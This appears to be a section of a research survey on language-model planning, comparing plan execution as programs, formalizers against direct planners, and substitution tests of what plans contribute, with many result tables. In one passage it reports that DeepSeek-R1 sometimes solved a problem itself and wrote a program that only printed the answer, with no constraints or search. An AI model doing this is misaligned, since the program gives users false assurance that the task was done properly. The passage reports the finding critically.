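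A program can run and still give the wrong answer, and this happened more often with the smallest model as the number of operations rose from two to four. Its Lean accuracy fell from 86.5% to 44.0%, slightly faster than its chain-of-thought accuracy did, while the share of its Lean programs that ran barely changed, from 98.3% to 96.3%.

Larger models also did better with Lean, without special training. On the hardest questions, with six digits and six operations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 94 of 100 correctly with Lean and 76 with chain of thought. Qwen3.5-27B answered 92 correctly with Lean and 21 with chain of thought. However, Liu and Ran switched off the models' extended reasoning before answering, so the gap could be much smaller in normal use.

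The advantage was also smaller on existing arithmetic datasets. Each cell below gives the chain-of-thought score followed by the Lean score, on 300 questions.

| Dataset | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 45.3% → 71.7% | 77.3% → 80.0% | 84.0% → 88.0% |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 46.3% → 54.3% | 60.7% → 66.7% | 85.7% → 80.7% |
| Math401 | 59.7% → 69.0% | 72.3% → 72.0% | 80.3% → 80.7% |

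On Math401, the advantage disappeared for the two larger models, where the methods differed by one question. On DeepMind Mathematics, it became a 5-point deficit for the largest model. About 11% of that model's Lean programs failed to run there, which is more than enough to explain the deficit. Both sets consist of direct computations, so there is little to plan, and writing a program mainly adds another way to fail.

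### PlanCompiler: plans from a fixed list of parts

A model that writes its own code can call a function that doesn't exist or change a variable's name halfway through. *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) removes most of this freedom by having the planner, GPT-4o-mini, pick from a registry of 25 prewritten operations, or nodes, instead of writing ordinary code. Nodes do things such as read a data file, filter rows or save a table to a database. The registry lists each node's input type, output type and required parameters.

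The system works in four stages:

1. The planner reads the task and the registry, then lists the nodes to use, their connections and their parameters.
2. A validator runs seven checks. Every node must exist in the registry, and every connection must link nodes in the plan. Each output must have the type that the next node expects. There can be no loops or unconnected nodes, each node after the first must have exactly one input, and every required parameter must be present. The validator rejects a plan that fails any check.
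3. A compiler puts the nodes in order and joins their prewritten code into one Python program.
4. Python runs the program, with no repairs and no further calls to a language model.

The type check is a rough precondition check. It can confirm that a step will receive a table, but not that the table has the right columns.

The list of required parameters can catch some underspecified plans. In an early version, the sorting node used a default direction if the plan didn't give one, so the plan could run normally and sort the data the wrong way. Harikumar made the direction a required parameter, so the validator now rejects plans without one before they run.

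Harikumar compared the system with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both writing Python freely, on 300 data-processing tasks. A system passed a task only if it succeeded on the first attempt in three separate runs.

| Tasks (50 in each set) | PlanCompiler | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nodes | 50 | 38 | 30 |
| 5–8 nodes | 50 | 36 | 23 |
| 8–10 nodes | 44 | 34 | 27 |
| 10 or more nodes | 48 | 38 | 36 |
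| Checks on data format | 44 | 20 | 26 |
| Saving to and reading from a database | 42 | 36 | 45 |
| Total | 278 | 202 | 187 |

The full set of tasks also cost less with PlanCompiler ($0.36) than with GPT-4.1 ($2.14) or Claude ($18.39). A small model was good enough as a planner because it had few decisions to make.

These results probably overstate PlanCompiler's general advantage, since Harikumar designed the tasks to fit the registry. About 45% of GPT-4.1's failures came from giving a column of counts a name other than "count", while PlanCompiler's counting node always uses that name. The same kind of mistake caused 13 of PlanCompiler's 22 failures, because its planner sometimes counted inside a database query, where it could write free text. If all these naming failures counted as successes, PlanCompiler would score about 97% and GPT-4.1 about 82%. The lead would shrink from 25 points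 to 15, which is still substantial.

In PlanCompiler's other nine failures, the validator rejected the plan, mostly because it passed a database connection to a node that expected a file. These plans didn't complete their tasks, but they did no damage. The 13 naming failures are more worrying because those programs passed every check and ran without an error message.

This reliability comes with a narrow range of tasks, since the tested version can't run plans that branch, repeat a node or combine two inputs.

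### RunAgent: a program in charge of a plan in words

RunAgent, the system that works through a plan written in ordinary English one step at a time, is a compromise. A language model interprets each step, but software controls the order. A plan can contain a few reserved words: IF for conditions, GOTO for jumps, and FORALL for repeating an instruction on every item in a list. FORALL is there because language models often process only some of the items.

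RunAgent also derives a list of constraints from the task before it starts, such as that a meeting to be scheduled must last an hour. After a step, one model call explains whether the result violates a relevant constraint, and a second call turns the explanation into a verdict. If the step fails, RunAgent tries again with a description of the error.

*RunAgent* compares three ways of using GPT-4o on scheduling, trip planning and university mathematics. In the second, GPT-4o receives the plan as text and has to follow it without help.

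| Task | GPT-4o, no plan supplied | GPT-4o with the plan as text | RunAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling | 58.3% | 46.9% | 81.1% |
| Trip planning | 3.07% | 6.69% | 14.73% |
| Statistics | 72.22% | 70.83% | 80.56% |
| Calculus | 70.73% | 65.85% | 78.05% |
| Differential equations | 50% | 42% | 62% |

On four of the five tasks, the plan made GPT-4o perform worse when it was given as text in the prompt, but better when RunAgent enforced it. In calendar scheduling, the plan lowered the score by 11.4 points as text and raised it by 22.8 points when enforced. *RunAgent* suggests that a plan in the prompt distracts the model from solving the problem without making it follow the steps.

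Enforcing the order is only one possible reason for the improvement. RunAgent also runs code, retries failed steps and makes many more model calls. Without the constraint checks, it scored 75.4% on calendar scheduling, so those checks account for about a quarter of the gain. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the other parts. In trip planning, Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 34.75% without RunAgent, so choosing a better model helped more than enforcing the plan.

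RunAgent's guarantees are also weaker than PlanCompiler's. In RunAgent, a language model decides whether an IF condition holds and whether a result breaks a constraint. If a step keeps failing, RunAgent uses an unchecked answer from a language model and continues to the next step.

### Do formalizers scale better than direct planners?

A formalizer leaves more of the work to the solver, because it only describes the problem and the solver finds the plan. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) presents this as a way to separate interpreting ordinary language from solving the resulting problem. In principle, formalizers should handle large problems much better, since a description grows far more slowly than the number of possible plans. Two papers that share an author, Li Zhang of Drexel University, reach quite different conclusions about whether this works.

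Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, found a large advantage for formalizing over direct planning on 200 block-stacking problems with 5 to 100 blocks. All three models they tested scored 20% or lower as direct planners once there were 30 blocks. As a formalizer, Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks.

By contrast, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) found in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that formalizers usually did worse. They tested each model on four datasets. Formalizing did worse than direct solving in 12 of 16 model-dataset pairings with reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, and in 4 of 8 pairings with other models. (The abstract gives a total of 15 rather than 16.) Formalizers also did poorly on larger problems. In 10 of 12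 pairings, Python formalizers were less than half as accurate on the problems with the most constraints as on those with the fewest.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Amonkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Block stacking | Calendars, trips, meetings and logic puzzles |
| Models | Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-5, o3-mini-high, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-32B |
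| What the formalizer writes | The starting state and the goal, in PDDL | The whole problem, in Python or for a solver called Z3 |
| What counts as correct | The file matches a reference file | The final answer satisfies every constraint |
| Typical errors | Missing or extra facts | Constraints with the wrong content |

Model strength doesn't explain the difference. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an old model without extended reasoning, stayed above 70% as a formalizer on problems with up to 80 blocks. The reasoning models Amonkar and colleagues tested usually did worse as formalizers, even on much smaller problems.

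The translation itself is a better explanation. In the block problems, the researchers supplied the action definitions. The descriptions listed one fact at a time, such as "Block 8 is on top of block 35", which turns almost word for word into a line of PDDL. The main difficulty is keeping track of a long list. When Qwen2.5-Coder translated one sentence at a time, its score on problems with 100 blocks rose from 30% to 100%.

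Scheduling problems require more interpretation. The model has to choose the variables, determine what each sentence rules out and, if it's writing Python, write the search too. Amonkar and colleagues examined a sample of failures by hand and attributed 95% of Qwen3's semantic errors to constraints with the wrong content. For example, one program treated a start time as an end time. Translating the sentences separately wouldn't necessarily prevent such mistakes.

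The scoring also favored formalizers in the block problems. The solver often crashed or ran out of time on large problems, so Jiang and colleagues counted a formalizer's file as correct if it matched the reference, while a direct planner had to produce the full sequence of moves. The 100% result at 100 blocks therefore measures translation, and a user would still need a solver that could solve the problem.

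Jiang and colleagues themselves warn that standard tests may overstate how well formalizers perform. Real descriptions are often short, such as "the first 10000 carts", while the formal version needs thousands of lines. When the researchers rewrote problems in this compact style, formalizers often did much worse. Models did better when they wrote a short Python program to generate the PDDL file, and with this method the best ones remained accurate on large problems.

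The choice of formal language can matter more than the choice between planning directly and formalizing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, tested language models on scheduling problems in which actions take time and can overlap. Some formalizers wrote PDDL2.1, a version of PDDL with durations, and others wrote input for CP-SAT, a constraint solver. With 100 actions, the CP-SAT formalizers scored 83%, the direct planners 5% and the PDDL2.1 formalizers 0%.

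The difference comes from how each language expresses a fact like "step 2 must finish before step 4 starts". In CP-SAT, this is one statement about two times. In PDDL2.1, step 2 needs an effect that records its completion, step 4 needs a precondition that requires that record, and the goal must list the steps to be completed. If the model omits one of these, the solver may still return a plan that solves a different problem.

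Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by having the models write a plain list of actions, durations and orderings, which ordinary software then converted into PDDL2.1. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 79.3%. This is good evidence that the models understood most of the problems but failed at writing the formal language.

Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, also found that success improved when models translated workflow problems into structured data for a symbolic planner to solve. But this depends on whether the model can produce the format. Two of the open models in the study wrote valid data every time, while three others failed in more than 90% of attempts.

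Both findings can be right. Formalizing helps when the problem is too large for a model to solve directly and the description translates easily into the chosen language. It hurts when the model can already solve the problem and the translation is difficult. Newer results are mixed too. According to *PDDLCoder* (2026), direct planning with DeepSeek v4 Flash beat every formalizer tested except PDDLCoder itself, but this ranking didn't always hold for other models.

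### Correct programs for the wrong problem

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter will execute a wrong program as written. A mistake in the translation often causes no error message. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 99% of the PDDL2.1 files had the right number of actions, but only about 1% had complete goals. Of the resulting schedules, 45% had the right total duration but only 5% were correct, so someone who checked only the duration would have accepted many bad plans.

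One remedy is to return the solver's errors to the model for correction, as *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) does. This works for files the solver can't use. Amonkar and colleagues also allowed up to five revisions, which fixed most crashes and many cases where the solver found no plan. Wrong plans didn't trigger a revision, because the solver couldn't detect them.

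A model can also write a working program without formalizing the problem. Amonkar and colleagues found cases where DeepSeek-R1 worked out an itinerary by itself and then wrote a program that only printed it. The program would run without error every time, but it contained no constraints and did no search, so running it offers no more assurance than reading the model's answer.

Handing a plan to software also removes the chance that the executor will notice a mistake such as the missing $50 threshold. For the same reason, programs adapt poorly when circumstances change. CP-SAT formalizers scored 98.8% on a set of simulated kitchen tasks. When new orders and other changes arrived during the work and the model had to rewrite the whole description, the score fell to 46.1%. Updating only the affected constraints raised it to 84.5%.

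### Tasks without a formal language

PlanCompiler can't build a plan if its registry lacks an operation the task needs, and LLM+P needs an expert to define the possible actions in advance. That effort may be worthwhile for a task that a company repeats thousands of times but is harder to justify for a one-off request.

For other tasks, nobody knows how to write the definitions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists the loss of information in translation among the basic weaknesses of solver-based methods. Suppose the shop's policy is to refund customers "whose complaint is reasonable". A program can calculate 10% of an order, but it has no precondition for "reasonable". The developer could replace the word with a rule, such as requiring complaints within 30 days, but that would change the policy. Or the program could ask a language model to judge each complaint, but the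 program was supposed to replace that kind of executor.

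## The view that plans help as information, not as instructions

Running a plan as a program makes sense only if its steps produce the result. When a language model executes the plan, the steps may matter much less. The plan may help by supplying a fact the model lacks or naming the right method, which the model then uses to solve the problem in its own way.

Suppose the refund question doesn't mention the $50 threshold, because the rule is in a policy document that only the planner has read. The executor answers $18 without a plan and $14 with the three-step plan. But it would probably also answer $14 if it received just the sentence "Only orders above $50 qualify." The plan's uplift would then come from the threshold, and clearer steps would add nothing.

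### Replacing a plan instead of removing it

Comparing results with and without a plan can't separate these explanations, because removing a plan removes its facts, method and steps together, and also shortens the text the executor reads. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), which compares agents with and without a plan in their history, recommends extra controls for this reason, including filler of the same length and shuffled plans.

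These controls are examples of substitution. The researcher keeps the executor and the task fixed and replaces the plan with texts that each preserve only part of it. For the refund plan, the substitutes could be:

- a paragraph of the same length about good customer service, to test whether extra text helps by itself
- the sentence about the $50 threshold, which keeps the fact and drops the steps
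- the three steps in the wrong order, which keeps the fact and breaks the procedure
- a plan for some other problem, to test whether the executor uses the plan at all

### Substitution in image generation

The most detailed study of this kind concerns image generators, some of which write a passage of text, called a think block, before producing an image. Developers have reported large improvements from this and usually describe the think block as a plan that the generator carries out. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, tested that description by replacing the think block.

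They define the plan value of a think block t for a prompt p as

V(t | p) = E[s(x, p) | p, t] − E[s(x, p) | p, ∅]

where x is the image, s is its score, E is the average over images, and ∅ means no think block. This is the same subtraction as uplift, with a score in place of a success rate. Earlier studies estimated it only for the text the generator wrote itself. Xu and colleagues estimated it for seven different texts, using the same generator settings and random seeds each time.

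The main generator was BAGEL-7B-MoT. The 215 prompts came from the WISE benchmark and describe things without naming them, such as "a bird embodying French heritage". A vision model that did not see the think block scored each image 0, 1 or 2 for how well it showed the right subject. Images generated without a think block averaged 0.87.

| Think block | Average words | Plan value |
|---|---|---|
| Filler about photography | 139 | −0.05 |
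| Name of the subject, from another model | 8 | +0.18 |
| Name of the subject, from the generator | 8 | +0.20 |
| One sentence from another model | 30 | +0.34 |
| The generator's own reasoning | 131 | +0.40 |
| Correct description plus the generator's elaboration | 132 | +0.48 |
| Correct description from the benchmark | 37 | +0.64 |

The filler result rules out length as the explanation. One sentence from the other model, Qwen3-8B, which had no connection to the generator, did about as well as 131 words of the generator's own reasoning. On the prompts where both were available, the difference was 0.04 points, which is no larger than its standard error.

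The text helped much more when it named the right subject. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues asked the generator to name each subject, and it was right for 53% of the 175 prompts they checked. Adding the generator's own name for the subject produced a gain of 0.33 when the name was correct and 0.05 when it was wrong. For prompts whose subject it had misnamed, adding the correct description produced a gain of 0.56. This is strong evidence that the generator could draw many of these subjects but failed to identify them from the prompt.

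If a think block helps by supplying missing information, it should add nothing when the generator doesn't need that information. To test this, the researchers sorted 200 prompts by their score without a think block, then measured plan value on a second set of images so that lucky or unlucky first images wouldn't distort the result.

| First score without a think block | Filler | Own reasoning | Correct description |
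|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (89 prompts) | +0.04 | +0.61 | +0.99 |
| 1 (51 prompts) | −0.27 | +0.41 | +0.51 |
| 2 (60 prompts) | −0.15 | −0.07 | 0.00 |

The generator's own reasoning did not help where the generator already succeeded. Xu and colleagues argue that a real plan could still have improved those images by arranging their contents better. But the score mainly measures whether the right subject appears, and these images already averaged 1.88 out of 2 in the second set, so a better arrangement would hardly have raised it.

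The human ratings also weaken one result in the main table. Two people rated images for 40 further prompts. They agreed that filler added nothing and that both the generator's reasoning and the correct description helped. But they scored images made with the description only 0.03 points higher than those made with the reasoning, with a standard error of 0.11, while the difference in the vision model's scores on the same prompts was 0.38. Xu and colleagues therefore claim only that the short description matches the reasoning.

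### What an image generator can carry out

Another of their experiments tested instructions more directly. For 20 scenes, the researchers wrote think blocks that specified an object's color, a number of objects, a left-right arrangement, and something that should be absent. They checked how often the images matched these specifications.

| Instruction | Not given | In the think block | In the user's prompt |
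|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 22% | 80% | 95% |
| Number | 18% | 35% | 43% |
| Left or right | 55% | 57% | 70% |
| Absence | 83% | 70% | 73% |

Only the color instruction had a large effect. The others had little effect even when they were in the user's prompt, so the main limit is the generator, not the think block. A plan that asks for two objects can't help much if the generator can't reliably draw two objects on request.

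In one of the systems, most of the plan never reached the executor. Qwen3-8B wrote plans for SDXL, an image generator that reads only the first 77 tokens of its input, and 93% of the plans were longer than that. When the researchers cut the plans to fit, 272 of 286 images were byte-for-byte identical to those from the full plans. Telling the planner about the limit raised the plan value from 0.18 to 0.28, but a single sentence identifying the subject did just as well.

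Xu and colleagues don't extend their conclusions to language. A language model produces its reasoning and its answer in one continuous text, whereas an image generator receives the think block through a component trained on captions. A handoff between two language models falls between these two cases. The plan comes from a different model, but the executor can read all of it and carry out instructions about numbers and order. It is therefore safer to apply the method to language models than to assume the results hold for them.

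### Plans for a diffusion language model

*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (St Sauver, 2026) reports the closest test in language. The executor was LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with a block of blanks and fills it in over many rounds, working on every position in parallel, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token after another. St Sauver suspected that diffusion models have trouble coordinating the parts of a long answer and that a fixed plan of about 100 tokens would help.

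On the GSM8K word problems, the effect depended heavily on the planner:

| Planner | LLaDA's accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | |
| LLaDA itself | 74.9% | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.8% | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.0% | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3% | +6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.2% | +11.6 |

The plans LLaDA wrote for itself made no significant difference. This fits the information view, since a model that plans for itself adds no outside knowledge. If having steps to follow were valuable in itself, LLaDA's own steps should have helped a little, though they may have been bad steps.

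The result for Llama 3.1 8B is harder to explain by knowledge alone. The model solved 82.0% of the problems by itself, more than LLaDA did, but its plans didn't help LLaDA. So a planner can be better than the executor at solving problems and still not write down what the executor needs.

St Sauver then kept Sonnet as the reference planner and changed the content of the plans:

| Text given to LLaDA | Accuracy | Change from no plan |
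|---|---|---|
| Plan with a plausible but wrong method | 59.3% | −16.3 |
| Plan for a different problem | 71.0% | −4.6 |
| Right method, altered numbers | 74.5% | −1.1 |
| Random tokens | 78.2% | +2.6 |
| Shuffled plan | 80.0% | +4.4 |
| Intact plan | 86.9% | +11.3 |

Random tokens raised accuracy by 2.6 points, so some of the benefit came from text without content. The shuffled plan kept the original vocabulary, and restoring its structure added another 6.9 points. But shuffling makes both the facts and the steps harder to understand, so this comparison can't show which of them LLaDA needed.

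The altered numbers are more informative. They left accuracy 1.1 points below the score with no plan and 12.4 points below the score with the intact plan. St Sauver concludes from the small first gap that the model follows a plan's strategy and is robust to its values, but the second gap is more relevant. If LLaDA had taken only the method from the plan and worked out its own values, accuracy should have stayed near 87%. Since altering the numbers removed the plan's whole benefit, either LLaDA relied on the correct values or the wrong ones misled it.

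These effects may be smaller in ordinary language models. The same Sonnet plans raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.7 points, about half of LLaDA's gain. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they raised Llama's score by 1.3 points and LLaDA's by 12.8. But on Countdown, a number puzzle, both models gained 12.1 points, so the difference depends on the task.

### Leaked answers

A plan can also help by revealing the answer, as some of TraceLift's mathematics plans did. This is an extreme case of a plan helping as information.

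Sonnet never saw the correct answers, but it could work them out while planning. St Sauver therefore searched the GSM8K plans for the correct final number:

| Plan | Problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't contain the answer | 1,022 | 80.1% |
| Contains it, but so does the problem | 85 | 83.5% |
| Contains it, and the problem doesn't | 212 | 88.7% |

The plans leaked the answer for 212 problems, or 16% of the total, and accuracy was 8.6 points higher with those plans than with answer-free ones. Multiplying that difference by 16% gives 1.4 points, which St Sauver treats as the most that leaks could have contributed to the 11.6-point gain.

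St Sauver compares the scores by category with the wrong no-plan baseline. The scores come from runs in which LLaDA could write 128 tokens, but the 75.6% baseline comes from runs with 256. The baseline for 128 tokens was 69.0%, so the answer-free plans scored about 11 points above it, not 4.5. However, that baseline covers all the problems, not just those 1,022. The larger gain strengthens the case that the benefit doesn't come mainly from leaked final answers.

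On the other hand, the leaks could account for more than 1.4 points. The problems with leaked answers may have been harder, in which case the leaks helped by more than the measured difference in accuracy. The search also looked only for the final number, so it would miss a refund plan that lists $6 and $8 when the answer is $14, even though the executor only has to add them. The large effect of altered numbers makes such partial leaks a serious possibility.

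In *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, Wang and Zhang (2026) prepare training data with a stricter filter, which screens for calculations as well as answers. Their models write a "preplan" that identifies the type of problem, useful concepts and likely pitfalls before writing a plan and a solution. A set of rules scores each preplan from 0 to 6 for signs of derivations or revealed answers. The researchers discard any preplan that scores above 2, even if it led to a correct solution.

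### Substitution in ordinary language models

Wang and Zhang also replaced the preplans after training. Their models were more typical language models than LLaDA, but each one wrote and used its own text, so there was no handoff between models. The scores below are for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with each answer chosen by majority vote over 16 attempts.

| Preplan | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
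|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 97.2% | 84.8% | 88.6% | 65.8% |
| Same sentences, shuffled | 96.4% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 57.8% |
| Generic, with no content | 94.2% | 80.2% | 86.4% | 59.4% |
| From a different problem | 46.8% | 27.8% | 36.4% | 37.0% |

Performance collapsed when the models were given preplans from a different problem, which Wang and Zhang take as proof that the models use the text. But replacing the preplan with generic text lowered performance by only 2 to 6 points. Wrong content therefore did far more harm than right content did good, so the size of the harm is a poor guide to the size of the benefit. The collapse may also reflect the training, which rewarded the models for writing plans that agreed with their preplans. An executor without that training might detect that the preplan was for a different problem.

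Other experiments show why filler is an important control. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, studied models that revise another model's draft. Their method splits the effect of a draft in two:

effect of draft = (result with draft − result with empty draft) + (result with empty draft − result with no draft)

On competitive programming problems, giving a model an empty program skeleton with instructions to improve it raised accuracy by 25.9 points for one model and 42.9 for another, compared with asking for a solution directly. Real drafts from weaker models did worse than the empty skeleton. Comparing those drafts only with having no draft would have made their content look helpful, when the benefit came from the format and the revision instructions. The content did help when a stronger model wrote the draft for a weaker one.

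Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in agents that reuse lessons from earlier tasks, in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. On simulated websites, removing the lessons lowered success, but replacing them with meaningless symbols or irrelevant sentences barely lowered it. This is a problem for the information view as well, because meaningless symbols contain no information. But many of the lessons were vague or generic, and a specific plan for the task might have mattered more.

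### Does harm from a wrong plan show that executors follow plans?

Researchers who judge plans by uplift can accept most of these results, because uplift doesn't depend on why a plan helps. If one correct sentence helps as much as 131 words, a planner trained on uplift should learn to write that sentence. It may be what the executor needs, because it settles a decision the executor would otherwise have to make. In the refund example, "Only orders above $50 qualify" is both a fact and an instruction to leave out the $40 order.

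They can also point to the harm from wrong plans. LLaDA lost 16.3 points when the plan named the wrong method, which couldn't have happened if it ignored its plans. St Sauver classified 169 of LLaDA's failures with Sonnet's plans and found none where the model had ignored the plan. In 100 of them, the plan was right and LLaDA made a mathematical mistake.

This reply is convincing against the idea that plans are just padding, but it is weaker evidence that executors carry out steps, because a false statement can mislead an executor as much as a bad instruction can. An executor that reads "Only orders above $70 qualify" will answer $8 whether or not it follows the rest of the plan.

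Better evidence comes from instructions that contain no new facts about the task. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave customer-service agents plans that differed only in which of two useful records to look up first. In the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up record A first 90.9% of the time with a plan that put A first, 84.9% with no plan, and 0.3% with a plan that put B first. The model clearly responded to the instruction, but comparing only the A-first plan with no plan would not have shown this, because the model usually chose A anyway.

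But following the plan didn't clearly help. In a separate set of 15 complete retail tasks, the same model succeeded 80.0% of the time without a plan, 77.8% with the A-first plan and 75.6% with the B-first plan. With so few tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance. Both records were useful in either order, so the instruction could add little. The experiment shows that executors can follow instructions, but leaves open whether good plans help because of their instructions.

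### Predictions that separate the two explanations

One way to separate them is to remove the steps from a plan and keep its facts and method. If plans work as information, results should barely change. St Sauver's comparison of four plan formats comes close to this test, although Sonnet wrote each format separately, so the content wasn't identical. These are LLaDA's scores with up to 256 tokens of output:

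| Plan | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 35.8% | 37.2% | 19.1% |
| Method in one or two sentences | 85.7% | 37.4% | 50.0% | 28.5% |
| List of steps | 84.9% | 36.6% | 48.8% | 21.5% |
| Key facts and pitfalls | 86.0% | 37.6% | 36.0% | 14.5% |
| Method and key facts | 87.2% | 41.8% | 48.2% | 31.2% |

Naming the method worked at least as well as listing the steps on all four tests. This favors the information view, although facts alone did not help with programming and hurt performance on the number puzzles. When the output was limited to 128 tokens, however, listing the steps scored 42.1% on HumanEval, compared with 32.3% for naming the method. Listing the steps may help more when the executor has little room to work them out.

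If a plan helps only as information, putting its steps in an impossible order should do little harm, because every fact is still there. Wang and Zhang's results with shuffled preplans don't settle this, because a preplan isn't supposed to contain a procedure. *From Plan to Action* (2026) reports that changing the order of phases in a plan for software repair slightly changed how agents behaved, and that one model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 196 problems instead of 191. But the new order was still workable. A stronger test would put "add the amounts" before "work out the amounts", and check both the answer and what the executor did.

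Changing a plan's format while keeping its content should matter only if the executor has to work through the plan. Kumar and colleagues trained two planners to write the same kinds of steps in two formats, structural markers and numbered prose. With Qwen3-8B as the executor, switching from markers to prose raised success on household tasks from 44.0% to 61.9% for one planner and from 45.5% to 67.9% for the other. With Claude Sonnet 5, success stayed between 94% and 97% in both formats. This favors the view that plans have to suit their executor, at least when the executor is weak. It isn't decisive, because they retrained the planners for each format, and the new planners may also have chosen different steps.

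The explanations differ most clearly when the executor already has every fact and knows the method. A plan should then add no useful information, but it could still help as instructions by keeping the executor on track through a long task. The image study can't test this, because the prompts the generator already drew correctly had almost no room to score higher. A suitable task would have many easy steps and a high chance that the executor loses track, such as calculating refunds on 300 orders with the full policy in the question. If a list of steps improved accuracy more than both filler and a restatement of the policy, missing information couldn't explain the difference.

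## Whether executors follow the plans they are given

A list of steps can keep an executor on track only if it follows them. Researchers who train planners on uplift assume that a better plan changes what the executor does. Researchers who want a program to run the plan expect language models to deviate from it. On the information view, deviating does little harm as long as the executor has read the plan.

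### Written plans and actual runs

Oota and colleagues compared the plans agents wrote with what the agents then did. They used four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified (real bug reports from software projects). They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B under three conditions:

- **No plan.** The model works in a loop known as ReAct. It reasons about the situation, takes one action, reads the result and repeats.
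- **Plan as text.** The model writes a plan, then works in the same loop with the plan in its prompt. Nothing forces it to follow the steps.
- **Plan built into the control flow.** The model chooses one of four types of plan, and ordinary software passes the task to an executor designed for that type. The paper's name for this is planning-as-routing.

The same model plans and executes in every condition. The four types of plan are:

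- **Predefined:** the executor carries out a complete plan and can't change it.
- **Sequential:** the executor carries out one step, looks at the result, and may revise the remaining steps.
- **Hierarchical:** an orchestrator splits the task into subgoals and delegates them to workers.
- **Search:** the planner writes up to four competing plans, the system tries each from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the most promising run without knowing which ones succeeded.

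For the runs with a plan as text, a rule-based verifier accepted a run only if it could match every step of the plan, in order, to the agent's actions. It allowed extra actions in between. For example, one six-step plan was to fetch a mug from a countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. The agent had to visit a second countertop to find the mug, but this didn't count against it.

| Runs that kept the plan's order | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
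|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper summarizes the rates on the first three benchmarks as 22–45%, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. For WebArena, the text gives rates of 65.6–69.1% and average plans of 3.3 to 3.8 steps, while the table gives 42.2–67.9% and 5.1 to 6.7 steps. The discrepancy matters because the paper attributes WebArena's higher rates to short plans. In the table, DeepSeek kept the order of 68.7% of its four- and five-step plans on WebArena but only 39.2% of those on Mind2Web, so plan length can't fully explain the difference.

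The models were less likely to follow longer plans in order. On ALFWorld, they did so in about 37 to 50% of runs with four or five steps, 5 to 21% with six or seven, and almost none with eight or more. Compounding errors explain some of this decline. An agent that follows each step 80% of the time would follow about 37% of plans with 4.5 steps and 23% of plans with 6.5. DeepSeek's results were close to this, at 36.7% and 21.4%, so it may have been no less reliable on each step of a longer plan. Qwen and Gemma declined more steeply than they would have if their success rate per step had stayed constant.

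The verifier's mistakes could produce a similar decline, since a verifier that misses a fixed share of completed steps will reject more long plans than short ones. To check the verifier, Oota and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the ALFWorld runs. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 between the verifier and one person, 0.34 between the verifier and the other, and 0.35 between the two people. The verifier therefore agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement was low in every case. The two people gave the same verdict on 71% of runs, compared with about 55% expected by chance. The study is good evidence that agents often depart from their plans, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

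### Does enforcing the plan explain the gains?

The success rates seem to make a strong case for enforcement. These are DeepSeek's:

| Condition | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 5.8% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Plan as text | 48.0% | 3.8% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Predefined executor | 55.6% | 4.8% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Sequential executor | 63.3% | 5.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
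| Hierarchical executor | 84.0% | 4.1% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
| Search executor | 91.8% | 5.7% | 40.0% | 58.0% |

Giving the models a plan as text made little difference. It raised the success rate in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in the other six, with changes between −2.4 and +4.4 points. All three models did slightly worse on Mind2Web with a text plan. By contrast, the hierarchical and search executors nearly doubled DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld.

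Oota and colleagues attribute the largest gains to how the agent executes its plan, but the search and hierarchical executors do more than follow a plan faithfully. The search executor made an average of 3.3 attempts per ALFWorld task, and the hierarchical executor divides the work among several model calls. Both generally used more computation than the ReAct loop.

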